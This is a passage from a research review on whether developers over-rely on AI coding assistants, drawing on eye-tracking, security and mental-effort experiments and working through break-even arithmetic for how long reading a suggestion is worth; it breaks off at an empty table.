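The factor of 1.4 applies before the interactions, which raise or lower it for each area. On 25 lines of fairly complex code, the label added about 15 seconds to a base of about 25, or 60%. On six lines with nested conditions, it added 5 seconds to a base of 15, or a third. It made hardly any difference on the shortest and simplest areas. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewing AI-labelled code takes more effort as the code gets more complex. That is plausible, but it rests on seven areas, and the individual estimates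 have wide intervals.

Saccade length, the distance the eye jumps between fixations, did not change. The estimate was 0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10, so the label could have shortened the average jump by at most about 7% or lengthened it by at most about 11%. Bertram and colleagues also found nearly equal jumps, 102 pixels for machine-labelled patches and 104 for human-labelled ones. Khojah and colleagues used saccade length to measure thoroughness, and they conclude that people reviewed labelled code for longer but no more thoroughly.

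That conclusion is probably too strong, because rereading the same lines adds fixation time without changing the average jump much. Some of the extra time may therefore have been spent on the kind of rereading that was associated with success in Smith and colleagues' bug search, but it may also have reflected confusion. One game developer said he gives human authors the benefit of the doubt when their code is oddly complex, but the same complexity looks strange to him in AI-written code.

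The experiment shows that a label can draw extra attention to code, but not what effect that attention has. The files contained planted faults in both labelled and unlabelled areas, so counting the faults that participants found would have helped to answer that question. But Khojah and colleagues did not score the reviews, and they told participants that nobody would assess their performance.

### What else the label contained

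In Khojah's experiment, the labelled version of an area differed from the unlabelled one not only in its apparent author but also in having highlighting and a prompt. Highlighting draws the eye to any code, and the prompt gave reviewers something to compare with the code. A reviewer who looks back and forth between the two will fixate on the code more often, even if they trust the chatbot completely. A fairer control would highlight the same lines and attach the same description, but attribute both to a colleague.

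The company's supposed policy required labels on all AI-generated code, so participants could infer that a person had written any unlabelled function. Some of the 40% difference may therefore come from participants checking unlabelled code less carefully, not from checking labelled code more carefully. The design can't separate these effects because participants heard about the policy before they opened the first file.

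The published analysis also doesn't show whether attention to the rest of each file changed, because it covers only gaze within the seven areas. Bertram's students had the same total time under both names but shifted where they spent it. If Khojah's participants did the same, the code around a labelled block got less attention, which would be a bad trade-off if the fault was there.

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers were studying. The invitation did not mention AI, but a highlighted banner about AI-generated code is a strong hint. People who guess a study's purpose tend to look where they think they should.

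### Two ways of using the prompt

Khojah and colleagues included the prompt mainly to make the label look realistic, but 14 of the 32 participants said they used the prompt in their review. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it. Seven treated it as documentation of the code's purpose, and two did both.

In the eye-tracking data, people who used the prompt as a requirement looked back and forth between it and the code. Those who used it as documentation read it first, then the code, and looked back at the prompt less often.

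Whether reviewers treat the prompt as a requirement or as documentation could affect whether they find faults. Suppose the label on the shop function quotes the prompt "orders of 50 or more ship free", but line 8 of the code says "more than 50". A reviewer who treats the prompt as a requirement will check line 8 against it and has a good chance of noticing the mismatch. A reviewer who treats it as documentation will believe that the function gives free delivery from 50 upwards, and may read line 8 expecting it to do so. This is only a guess, because Khojah and colleagues did not test whether either group found more faults.

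The prompt can also be wrong. One engineer pointed out a mismatch between the prompt and the code and asked the change's author which was intended. Another criticised the prompt as unclear. Both comments would be useful to a team, and the reviewers needed to see the prompt to make them. The researchers recommend that tools let reviewers view the prompt when they want it.

### What reviewers say and what they do

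Twenty of Khojah's 32 participants said that the label did not change how they reviewed. One engineer quickly decided that "it's all code" and that all of it deserved the same care. But the label increased fixation time on average, and the researchers describe an unconscious pull towards the labelled parts.

The averages alone don't prove that those 20 people were mistaken. If the label had no effect on them, the other 12 would have had to spend about twice as long on labelled code to produce an overall factor of 1.4, which is a large effect but a possible one. The researchers found no consistent gaze pattern that separated the people who said they had changed their criteria from those who said they had not, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Comparing the size of the label effect in the two groups would test it directly, but the researchers do not report those figures.

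The 12 who said they had changed their criteria did so in different ways, depending on what they expected from AI. Those who trusted it more expected sound logic and poor style, so they looked at readability and consistency. One test manager said he trusted AI-written code more than human code and paid it little attention unless he had time to spare, but his gaze recording showed that he spent more time on the labelled segments. Those who trusted AI less concentrated on the logic. A developer with two years' experience thought that tests and automatic checks would catch a human's mistakes, while an AI's code might pass them all and still be wrong. Someone who shared his suspicion would check line 8 of the shop function, while someone who took the manager's approach would check the variable names.

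Many participants also said they reviewed labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues again see a gap between what people said and what they did, because participants took longer but moved their eyes in the same way. But a reviewer who reads the same lines twice could reasonably call that more thorough.

The researchers partly blame employers. Participants' companies typically told them to be careful with AI-written code without explaining what that meant, so they improvised. One engineer glanced at the code for anything "absolutely stupid" and otherwise relied on the tests.

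Self-reports about other cues have similar problems. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, cite eye-tracking research in which every participant looked at the author's picture on a pull request, but only 2% reported doing so. This doesn't show that the picture biased their decisions, but people evidently don't reliably report what they looked at.

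### Labels for urgency and seniority

A label can change how people read code even if it doesn't mention AI. The patches in *An Eye for Trust* came from the project Bertram's students had worked on and appear to address the same six bugs. The labels gave a priority and described each patch's author as either a "Senior Developer" at $100 an hour or a "Developer" at $40. *Exploring Social Signals in Code Review* appears to be a conference paper on the same experiment, so the two papers should not count as separate evidence.

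Students spent an average of 449 seconds on high-priority patches and 406 seconds on low-priority ones, a significant difference. They also rated the high-priority patches higher in quality, though the priority label had nothing to do with the code. They accepted 56% of high-priority patches and 50% of low-priority ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People also paid more attention to the unit tests under the high-priority label, and more to the changed methods under the low-priority label. Bertram and colleagues found the same shift towards the tests when patches were labelled as machine-generated. They suggested that students wanted to check whether a machine's patch was correct, or expected its code to be hard to read. Neither explanation fits a label that only marks the bug as urgent, so people may consult the tests more whenever a label gives them a reason to take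 extra care.

Priority affected how long students spent on a review, but the seniority label did not significantly affect time, accuracy or acceptance. Reviews averaged 429 seconds for senior authors and 420 for junior ones (p = .9), although Butler and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that seniority affects review time. Students looked somewhat more at the relevant methods when a senior developer had supposedly written them.

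*An Eye for Trust* also reports a gap between what people said and what they did, but it is less convincing than Khojah's. About 68% of the students said that urgency did not affect their decision to accept or reject a patch, and the paper describes them as surprisingly unaware of its influence. Urgency did change how long the students looked at the patches and how highly they rated them, but the question was about the decision. Those decisions did not differ significantly, so most of the students may have been right.

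### Does the label change the verdict?

Butler and colleagues tested AI and seniority labels together on 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers attributed the code at random to a beginner or a very senior engineer, and told the reviewer that the author had or had not used AI.

The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. On a standardised scale of the author's competence, the difference was −0.034 (95% interval −0.130 to 0.061). But engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labelled as a junior author's work. Neither label changed how many comments they left. The experiment did not track eye movements, so it can't show whether the engineers read AI-labelled code for longer before giving it the same rating.

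Nearly all participants (98%) used AI to write code, and Butler and colleagues suggest that a penalty for AI use fades as the practice becomes normal. They cite an experiment by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company, in which only reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves rated engineers who used it as less competent. Microsoft sells AI coding tools and employs most of the paper's authors, so a replication elsewhere would be valuable.

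Butler's result may also differ from Khojah's because of the label. Butler's label was an unhighlighted line in the message describing the change. Reviewers mentioned AI in about 12% of their feedback on AI-labelled code and 3% of their feedback on the rest, so some of them noticed the label, but nobody checked how many. Butler's label also named a person who had used AI and remained responsible for the code, whereas Khojah's banner attributed the code to the chatbot.

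Reviewers have sometimes judged a patch differently when told that a machine wrote all of it. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) used brain imaging and eye tracking and found that the apparent author biased reviews even when the quality of the code was the same. According to Butler and colleagues' summary, engineers rejected patches labelled as machine-written more often than those labelled as human-written. That experiment predates language-model assistants, and the students in Bertram's study the same year showed no such tendency.

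*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises a larger and more relevant experiment, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a suggested revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI had no statistically supported effect on acceptance, but greater complexity made developers accept more incorrect revisions. Khojah's participants spent the most extra time on labelled code when it was complex, which is where developers are more likely to miss errors. It is unknown whether 15 more seconds would have stopped any of the 385 developers from accepting an incorrect revision.

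All these experiments use a label with two values, but real code is often harder to classify. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) points out that AI generation, prompting, manual editing and checking can be so intertwined that a reviewer can't easily tell AI-assisted code from AI-authored code. If an AI tool writes the shop function and a developer then rewrites everything except line 8, a label crediting the developer is mostly accurate but wrong about line 8, the one line that matters.

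## When is a quick look over-reliance?

A quick look at AI-written code is over-reliance only if the code is wrong and a reasonable check would have caught the error. Gaze recordings and acceptance logs do not show which outputs were wrong, so researchers have to establish that separately to measure over-reliance.

### Two shares instead of one acceptance rate

The basic measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that a developer accepts. It has to be considered together with the share of right outputs that the developer rejects, because a developer who rejects everything never accepts a fault but gets no use out of the tool. In research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance "misuse" and distinguish it from "disuse", in which people neglect automation that would have helped them.

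Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong, and four developers handle them differently.

| Developer | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Acceptance rate | Share of wrong accepted | Share of right rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots every fault | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Accepts four in five without reading | 64 | 16 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Prefers tidy code, and the faulty code is tidy | 60 | 20 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
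| Accepts only simple, familiar code | 40 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 50% |

The first three developers have the same acceptance rate, though one accepts no faulty suggestions and another accepts all 20. A high rate proves that a developer accepted faulty suggestions only when it exceeds the share that were correct. Someone who accepts 95 of these 100 must have accepted at least 15 faulty ones. But a manager who sees only the 95% doesn't know how many were correct, and if 97 had been, the developer could have accepted 95 without accepting a faulty one. A low rate doesn't prove that a developer was careful either, since someone who accepts only 20 could have accepted the 20 faulty ones.

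Kaufman and Murali's experiment with AI-written assertions comes close to measuring both shares. Their programmers failed to recognise 51% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones. Tossing a coin would have given about 50% for each, so the programmers did no better than chance on the incorrect assertions but clearly better on the correct ones.

The share of wrong outputs that developers accept is an upper limit on over-reliance, because some faults would get past any reasonable check. The share also depends on when acceptance is measured. A developer who accepts the shop function, tests it with a basket worth 50 and corrects line 8 has accepted a wrong output, but only for a minute. Counting the faults that remain when the developer submits the code would be fairer than counting how often the developer pressed Tab to accept a suggestion.

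### Attention relative to what the task warrants

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators call watching an automated system too little "complacency". Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Developers face this competition when they are working out the next line while AI suggestions keep appearing. Review experiments may miss much of the complacency that occurs at work, because a participant whose only task is to review four files has nothing else competing for attention.

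But judging that someone looked too little requires a standard for how much is enough. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety, quotes Moray and Inagaki's 2000 objection that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect a signal. An operator with six instruments can't watch them all constantly, and looking more at one means looking less at another. Even someone who divides their attention optimally will sometimes miss a failure. A miss therefore doesn't show complacency unless the operator looked less often than the error rate and the stakes warranted.

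*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this idea to a flight simulation with one automated task. The model scores how people divide their attention, so researchers can compare them with the best strategy instead of judging them by what they missed. In earlier data, people with constantly reliable automation scored worse. The best strategy in that simulation did not depend on how reliable the automation was, but it does in the simpler calculation for code that follows.

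### What a look is worth

Reading a suggestion before accepting it is worthwhile if it saves more time than it takes. Suppose 5% of suggestions contain an error, reading has a 60% chance of finding it, and a missed error takes 30 extra minutes to fix later. Reading is then worthwhile if it takes less than 54 seconds per suggestion on average.

```text
break-even time = chance of an error
                  × chance that reading finds it
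                  × extra time to fix it later
                = 0.05 × 0.60 × 30 minutes
                = 0.9 minutes, or 54 seconds
```

If five of 100 suggestions are wrong and reading finds three of them, saving 90 minutes, then reading breaks even at 54 seconds per suggestion. This break-even time changes a great deal with the assumed numbers.

| Chance of an error | Chance that reading finds it | Extra time to fix later | Break-even time per suggestion |
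|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 30 minutes | 54 seconds |
| 1% | 60% | 30 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 20% | 60% | 30 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 5% | 10% | 30 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 5% | 60% | 2 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| 5% | 60% | 8 hours | 14.4 minutes |

Even the average look of 0.9 seconds that Alakmeh and colleagues recorded could be enough. If one suggestion in 100 were wrong, reading caught half of the errors, and each error took three minutes to fix later, a look of that length would, on average, save as much time as it took. The shorter looks at each token that Al Madi measured with Copilot could also save time overall, or they could miss errors that take longer to fix later.

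The break-even time is an upper limit on how long to read, and the best time is usually shorter. Suppose that in the first case a 10-second read finds 40% of errors and a 40-second read finds 60%. The short read saves 36 seconds and takes 10, a net gain of 26. The long read saves 54 seconds and takes 40, a net gain of 14. The extra 30 seconds of reading save only 18, so stopping after 10 seconds is the better choice even though it misses more errors.

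Other checks also reduce the value of reading. If the project's tests catch four of the five errors, only one suggestion in 100 still contains an undetected error, and the ceiling on reading time falls from 54 seconds to 11. It may fall further, because errors that the tests miss are probably harder to see. Rare but severe errors raise the ceiling. Suppose one error in 500 lets an attacker into the system, and the company loses 1,000 hours of work as a result. That adds two hours to the average loss per error. If reading catches these errors as often as it catches others, the ceiling rises from 54 seconds to 4.5 minutes.

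### Why developers rarely know these numbers

Developers could estimate the error rate from experience, but they learn only about the errors they catch and the ones that soon cause trouble. A customer who pays 5 too much for delivery may never complain, and the developer who accepted line 8 would then keep counting it as a success.

Error rates also change with the tool and the task. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (Klemmer, Horstmann et al., 2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure Copilot suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%. A developer who judged Copilot by its older version would have been too suspicious of the newer one. That developer could also trust it too much after moving from routine code, which it handles well, to encryption.

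Reviewers can't easily estimate their chance of finding an error, since nobody tells them what they missed. They also can't be sure how much work a late fix will take, and that work often falls on somebody else, such as a colleague on call. A developer who considers only their own time will spend less time reading the code than the company would want.

### Beginners whom the tool misled

The second number, the chance that reading finds the error, is particularly low for beginners. In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students in a first programming course write a short C++ program with help from Copilot and ChatGPT. The program had to accept any number of integers and report whether more were positive or negative. Students had 35 minutes and thought aloud while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Their professor had used both tools in class from the first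 day and had often discussed wrong answers, so the students had plenty of warning. The assistants are now out of date, and current ones may not make the same mistakes.

All but one student finished, but the researchers judged that ten had lost track of their own problem-solving, for instance by solving the wrong problem or believing that a badly flawed program was nearly done. The paper reports that students with such difficulties accepted 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions on average, and the rest accepted 24.5%. Those averages match the paper's figures for individual students only if the student who didn't finish is counted as having no difficulties, even though that student had five of the difficulties listed. Counting that student among those with difficulties changes the averages to 32.5% and 25.1%.

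Even the corrected gap is weak evidence about any one student. One student accepted 33% of suggestions and finished in five minutes, but read each important suggestion and compared it with the problem description. Another accepted only 17% but took 28 minutes, copied a whole program from ChatGPT, and then asked the researcher how a loop stops. The second student would look more careful in a log of Copilot acceptances.

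The researchers labelled two students as misled by a tool. One planned a loop correctly, but Copilot then suggested a line inside it that added each number to a total. The task was to count the numbers, not add them, but the student created the missing variable and carried on. After the student had found the mistake and was counting correctly, ChatGPT advised going back to adding.

The other student accepted a line that created five variables for the input, then deleted the fifth because the sample input had four numbers. The student guessed that there would always be four and wrote nearly the same block of code four times. The finished program passed one test out of 25. Both suggestions were valid C++, and a reader who didn't have the task clearly in mind could have looked at them for a long time without seeing anything wrong.

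The gaze recordings show two different failures. When the student with the four variables finally asked ChatGPT what was wrong, the answer included four helpful points of explanation. The student skipped them and went straight to the code, copied it closely, and submitted the result successfully. A third student looked a great deal, going back and forth between ChatGPT's program and their own, but while writing the inside of the loop, they were looking at the part of ChatGPT's code that decides what to print. More looking would not have helped this student, who couldn't tell which parts corresponded. By contrast, a student who finished comfortably had a clear plan to compare suggestions to, and rejected many of them after only a glance.

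The comparison with an earlier experiment raises a different concern. When Prather and colleagues gave the same problem to 31 students in 2018, before these tools existed, 11 ran out of time, and all 11 knew that they could not solve it. With AI, nine of the ten who struggled reached a working program, and many of them said afterwards that the tools had supported their own ideas. The researchers, who had watched them work, doubted that they would have finished without AI, though nobody can verify that.

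### Working code that students don't understand

Checking AI-generated code is harder for students who are extending an existing program, because they have to know how the new code fits with the old. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two similar features to a 3,818-line web application, the first without Copilot and the second with it. Each feature had 13 automated tests, and after each feature the students took a 15-point quiz on how the application worked.

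With Copilot, students passed an average of 7.2 tests instead of 4.2 and finished the first part of the work in about half the time. Their quiz scores changed little, at 7.3 points with Copilot and 7.9 without (p = .59). Everyone worked without Copilot first, so by the second quiz they had spent longer with the application, which might have raised their scores, but they may also have been more tired. With 15 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in either direction.

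One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer, then scored 5 out of 15 on the quiz. Judging by the tests, the answer was right, so this wasn't over-reliance under the definition used here. But if the answer had contained a fault that the tests missed, the student would have had little chance of finding it.

Qiao and colleagues also compared the eight students who scored highest on the second quiz with the other seven. The higher scorers went from writing code (typing it themselves or taking it from Copilot) to viewing code 10.8 times on average, and the lower scorers 2.3 times. That ratio of 4.7 partly reflects how much more the higher scorers wrote. When they stopped writing, the higher scorers turned to viewing code about 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the lower scorers, so the difference in habit is closer to a factor of two. The lower scorers spent 24% of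 their time looking at Copilot's responses, three times the higher scorers' share, which is another reason not to equate time spent looking at AI output with a good check.

Rereading code may improve understanding, but students who already understand web applications are also more likely to know what to reread. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in an earlier experiment with the same application and features, reported in *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*. Ten undergraduates passed 6.3 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without. The six weaker performers spent more of their code-writing time pasting from the chat, while the four stronger ones tended to take smaller suggestions. The researchers inferred attention from the position of the cursor, so a student who read pasted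 code closely without touching the mouse could look the same as one who wasn't paying attention. They acknowledged that eye tracking would have been more reliable.

*Beyond the Prompt* used eye tracking with novices who wrote summaries of code. AI help made the summaries longer at every level of experience but had no significant effect on their quality, whether people or software judged it. The least experienced novices tended to ask the AI for a summary outright, and used it less to clarify the code or evaluate a summary they already had. Asking outright leaves them with nothing of their own to compare the answer with. The abstract doesn't report how many wrong summaries the novices accepted, so the experiment is evidence about how they used the AI, but not yet about over-reliance.

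### Insecure code accepted with confidence

Security flaws are hard to catch by checking code because insecure code usually works. The best-known experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), gave 47 people, mostly students, five short tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and 14 could not.

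| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

The pattern is fairly consistent, but one person makes up 7 percentage points of the group without AI. When the researchers pooled the tasks and controlled for experience and security training, the effect of having the assistant had a p-value of .056. The effect did not pass their corrected threshold on any single task. So the abstract's claim that people with AI wrote "significantly less secure code" is stronger than this analysis supports.

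The paper also gives conflicting figures for the database task, where an insecure answer lets a user run database commands by typing them into the name field. In the text, 36% of people with AI and 7% of people without it wrote such code, a statistically significant difference. But in the results table, the figure for people without AI is 21%, which would not be a significant difference.

The results on confidence are more directly relevant to over-reliance. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among people whose encryption answers were insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. People who trusted the assistant more were also more likely to have insecure answers.

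Some of them had checked the code. One participant received working but insecure code for signing messages, fixed a missing import, wrote tests, saw them pass, and submitted the code. The tests checked that the function produced a signature, but not whether an attacker could forge one. Testing the shop function with baskets worth 20 and 80 similarly misses the case of a basket worth 50, but here the participant might not have known that there was another case to test.

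Later experiments have not settled whether AI makes code less secure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of these experiments. Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 students a task in C and found at most 10% more critical security bugs with AI. Asare and colleagues studied 25 students and professionals and found that Copilot improved security, but only on the harder problem.

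Mousavi and colleagues' own experiment is the most relevant to working developers. They recruited 44 freelance professionals with at least a year of Java experience and told them that their code would be evaluated for both correctness and security. Each developer had two tasks, opening an encrypted connection to a server and getting a user's permission to read their Gmail inbox, and did one with Copilot and the other without. The researchers balanced the order of the tasks and which one came with Copilot.

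Many more developers got the harder program working with Copilot, but it made almost no difference to security. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers produced a working version of the Gmail task, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 developers and 62 minutes without it. None of the programs the researchers examined was fully secure in either condition. For the encrypted connection, 18 of 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it chose an outdated protocol or failed to specify a safe version. Nobody in either group made the program check that the server's certificate matched the intended server, so an impostor could pose as that server.

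Few developers recognised that their code was insecure. After each task, they rated whether they had solved it securely, and they said they had not in only 11 of the 88 ratings. Three of those 11 ratings followed work with Copilot and eight followed work without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The professionals were overconfident about insecure code whether or not an AI had helped to write it.

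The developers failed to check the insecure code they accepted from Copilot, but most would probably have written something equally insecure themselves, which makes it harder to call this over-reliance. Using Copilot did not make their programs measurably less secure. Everyone failed at least one security requirement, though, so a count of fully secure programs couldn't have shown a difference between the groups even if one existed.

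By the break-even calculation, another minute of reading would have been worth almost nothing, because they had almost no chance of finding the missing certificate check that way. Asking Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices would have helped with some flaws. When the researchers reopened the saved chats and made this request, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of the unsafe protocol but only 42% of the missing certificate checks. For the Gmail task, it neither fixed nor mentioned three of the protections that every program lacked. It seems fair to call accepting the unsafe protocol over-reliance, because a one-sentence request would usually have removed it. Accepting the flaws that the same request left in place is harder to call over-reliance.

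Only two of the 44 developers clearly raised security with Copilot on their own initiative. One asked it to review the finished Gmail code, got several sensible recommendations, and left without following them. The other began by telling Copilot that it was a security expert. The code in Copilot's first answer accepted every certificate from every server, and Copilot corrected this only when the developer asked it to double-check. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, which was an old model by the time the paper appeared, so newer assistants may make fewer of these mistakes.

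### Do professionals over-rely less than novices?

Professionals probably catch more faults of the kinds they know, but the evidence doesn't show that they are generally safe from over-reliance. Prather's beginners and Mousavi's freelancers worked on such different tasks that their results aren't directly comparable. Perry's experiment included both students and professionals, but only about seven were professionals.

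Knowledge of the particular subject may matter more than job title. In Perry's experiment, people without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs into their database code, compared with 7% for people with it. For encryption, the figures were 22% and 9%. On the signing and file tasks, the two groups copied at nearly the same rate, so security experience was associated with more selective copying only on some tasks. Copying is also an imperfect sign of trust, because people can edit what they copy. When Perry and colleagues compared final answers with the closest AI output, they found that 87% of the secure answers had needed significant edits.

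Professionals in Mousavi's study were more likely to produce a working Gmail program if they had more programming experience, or if they had used the same code library before. Less experienced programmers tended to judge the security of their code less accurately, but that trend was not significant. Kaufman and Murali's participants were mostly professionals, but they still missed half of the incorrect assertions.

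The stakes also differ between these groups, and lab experiments mostly remove them. Perry's participants received a $30 gift card, and Mousavi's received 100 Australian dollars even if their programs didn't fully work. No attacker would ever reach the code. An undetected flaw has no consequences for a participant who wants to finish and go home, so by the break-even calculation they should spend no time looking for it. Some of the carelessness in these experiments may be a sensible response to the lack of stakes. A professional whose team will have to get up at night when the code fails has a reason to read for longer, but only if they expect reading to find something.

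## Does checking AI-written code take less mental effort?

Nobody has shown that checking AI-written code takes less mental effort, and the two most relevant experiments suggest opposite effects. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found signs that students worked harder when an AI explained code to them. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) found weaker signs that students worked less hard when an AI helped them write code. Neither experiment isolated the work of checking code that an AI had written. Tang's experiment came closer, and it found that people who knew Copilot had written the code rated their effort higher than those who didn't know.

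### How researchers estimate effort

Researchers can't observe mental effort directly, so they measure things that tend to change with it. All of these also change for other reasons.

| Measure | Usual sign of more effort | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Wider pupils | A darker screen or room |
| Blink rate | Fewer blinks while reading | Fewer large shifts of gaze |
| Brain waves (EEG) | More theta and less alpha activity | Drowsiness; muscle and eye movements |
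| Skin conductance | More sweat on the skin | Stress, surprise or heat |
| NASA-TLX questionnaire | Higher ratings | A frustrating result that colours the memory |
| Detection response task | Slower or missed answers to a signal | Drowsiness, or busy hands |

Light is the main problem with pupil size as a measure of mental effort, and Khojah and colleagues controlled both the screen brightness and the room lighting before recording. Experiments with AI have a further difficulty because looking from a dark code editor to a white chat window narrows the programmer's pupils, which could hide a real increase in effort.

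Blinks are ambiguous in a different way. People blink less when they read demanding material on a screen, but Burelli and colleagues note that people blink more with effort in physical and listening tasks. Programming with a chat assistant is mostly reading, so the researchers expected fewer blinks to mean more effort. Their software counted a blink whenever the eye tracker lost the eye for 200 to 400 milliseconds, so it could also count a brief tracking failure as a blink.

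An EEG records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When a task gets harder, slow theta waves (4 to 8 cycles a second) tend to strengthen at the front of the head, while alpha waves (8 to 12 cycles a second) weaken further back. Researchers often divide theta strength by alpha strength to estimate mental effort. If theta strength falls from 6 to 5 and alpha strength rises from 3 to 4, the ratio drops from 2 to 1.25, which suggests less effort. Drowsiness can also strengthen theta and weaken alpha, so a sleepy person may look as if they are working hard.

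Skin conductance rises with any kind of arousal, because arousal causes sweating. It may therefore peak suddenly when a programmer discovers that a suggestion is wrong, even if they have not thought hard. Still, the measure seems to work to some extent outside the laboratory. Burelli and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brandebusemeyer and colleagues in which professional developers wore wristbands for a normal working day. The developers' skin conductance rose with the effort they reported.

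With the NASA-TLX, people rate a task they have just finished on its mental, physical and time demands, and on their own performance, effort and frustration. The ratings measure how the work felt, which matters in its own right, but they rely on memory and can't show how the difficulty changed during the task.

The detection response task, which comes from research on drivers, measures how much attention a person has to spare. According to *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, the standard version gives a signal, such as a light or a buzz, at random intervals of three to five seconds, and the person presses a button each time. As the main task gets harder, people respond more slowly and miss more signals. Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, warn that the method's biggest disadvantage is that responding to the signals also affects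 how people do the main task. A bored person may also respond slowly, and Biondi (2024), in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*, adds that the method is less suited to measuring low workloads and risky as the main source of evidence about someone's state.

### Understanding code with an AI's help

White and colleagues used the detection response task with 20 students from two Java courses at Colorado State University. Each student read six short programs, two each of about 30, 45 and 70 lines. For one program of each size, they could ask Google's assistant Gemini anything they liked in a browser on a second screen. They had at most four to six minutes per program, depending on its length. They then lost access to Gemini and answered four multiple-choice questions with the code still in view. A small motor on the student's shoulder or arm buzzed every few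 seconds throughout, and the student pressed a button on one thumb in response.

Students took 11.2% longer to respond to the buzz in tasks with Gemini, which would add 56 milliseconds to a 500-millisecond response. They missed about 7% of the buzzes with Gemini and 3% without it. Responses were 12.7% slower while students were reading and 6.9% slower during the questions, when nobody had Gemini. The slowdown appeared at all three program lengths and did not detectably depend on how much Java the students knew.

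Typing could have produced part of this result, because students typed only in the AI condition and it is hard to press a thumb button while typing a question to Gemini. The researchers removed those moments, which made up 2.6% of the data. Including them would have raised the slowdown to 13.5%. The result still includes other effects of using a chat window, such as turning to a second screen and finding one's place again in the code. A developer with an assistant inside the editor might be less affected by these.

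The 11.2% is also less certain than its p-value (below .001) suggests. The analysis used 8,048 responses, but they came from only 20 people doing 120 tasks. White and colleagues accounted for some students being slower and some programs being harder, but they don't describe accounting for Gemini slowing some students more than others. If Gemini did, the true uncertainty is larger. Half the students said they never or rarely used tools like Gemini, so the extra work might be lighter for regular users.

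#### Did it feel easier?

The students' ratings didn't differ significantly between the conditions on either the NASA-TLX (p = .18) or a single question about difficulty (p = .16). Not reporting extra effort isn't the same as feeling that the work was easier, so the ratings don't support the paper title's suggestion that the students felt they were working less. The results don't include the average ratings, so they don't show which condition scored higher.

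Differences in measurement may partly explain why responses slowed while ratings stayed the same. Thousands of button presses can reveal a small change that 120 questionnaires would miss. Students also filled in the questionnaires after answering the questions without Gemini, so they may have been rating the part of the task where the measured gap was smallest. Collecting ratings immediately after the reading would allow a better comparison.

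#### Did the extra effort help?

The students understood the programs equally well with and without Gemini, averaging 3.22 out of 4 with it and 3.23 without. They got all four questions right in 30 of 60 tasks with Gemini and 35 of 60 without. Many scores were at or near the maximum, so the experiment could not have shown much benefit from Gemini even if it would have helped with harder code.

White and colleagues suggest that students using Gemini had to manage the assistant as well as understand the code. They attribute the slower responses during the questions to a weaker grasp of the code, because students who had relied on explanations had traced less of it themselves. That is plausible, but the students may instead have been more tired by then, or may have gone back to reread the code. The equal scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

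The students' later comments suggest that effort is not a reliable measure of careful checking. Some compared Gemini's explanation with their own reading of the code, especially when the code was complicated. About a quarter let the explanation replace most of their reading. One of them complained that the AI's excessive writing took longer to read and that they missed vital information in the code. That student could have worked hard without ever looking at the comparison on line 8 of the shop function.

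The programs came from the researchers, not from an AI, so the experiment can't show whether AI-written code is harder to read than code written by a person. The students either checked an AI's explanation of the code or chose not to.

### Writing code with an AI's help

Burelli and colleagues registered their study plan in 2025, before collecting data, and reported the results in 2026. They tested 60 computer science students, 34 in Bari and 26 in Copenhagen. Each student did two Java tasks, with 20 minutes for each: connecting a mobile device to a network and building a simple online shop. Students used ChatGPT for only one of the tasks, and the researchers balanced the order. The requirements were mostly diagrams, which made them harder to paste into ChatGPT.

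The researchers expected ChatGPT to do some of the work of producing a solution, so they predicted signs of lower effort on most measures. They recorded brain waves and gaze at both universities, but skin conductance and heart rate only in Bari, because they could not get the wristbands that measure these in Copenhagen.

| Measure | Prediction with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
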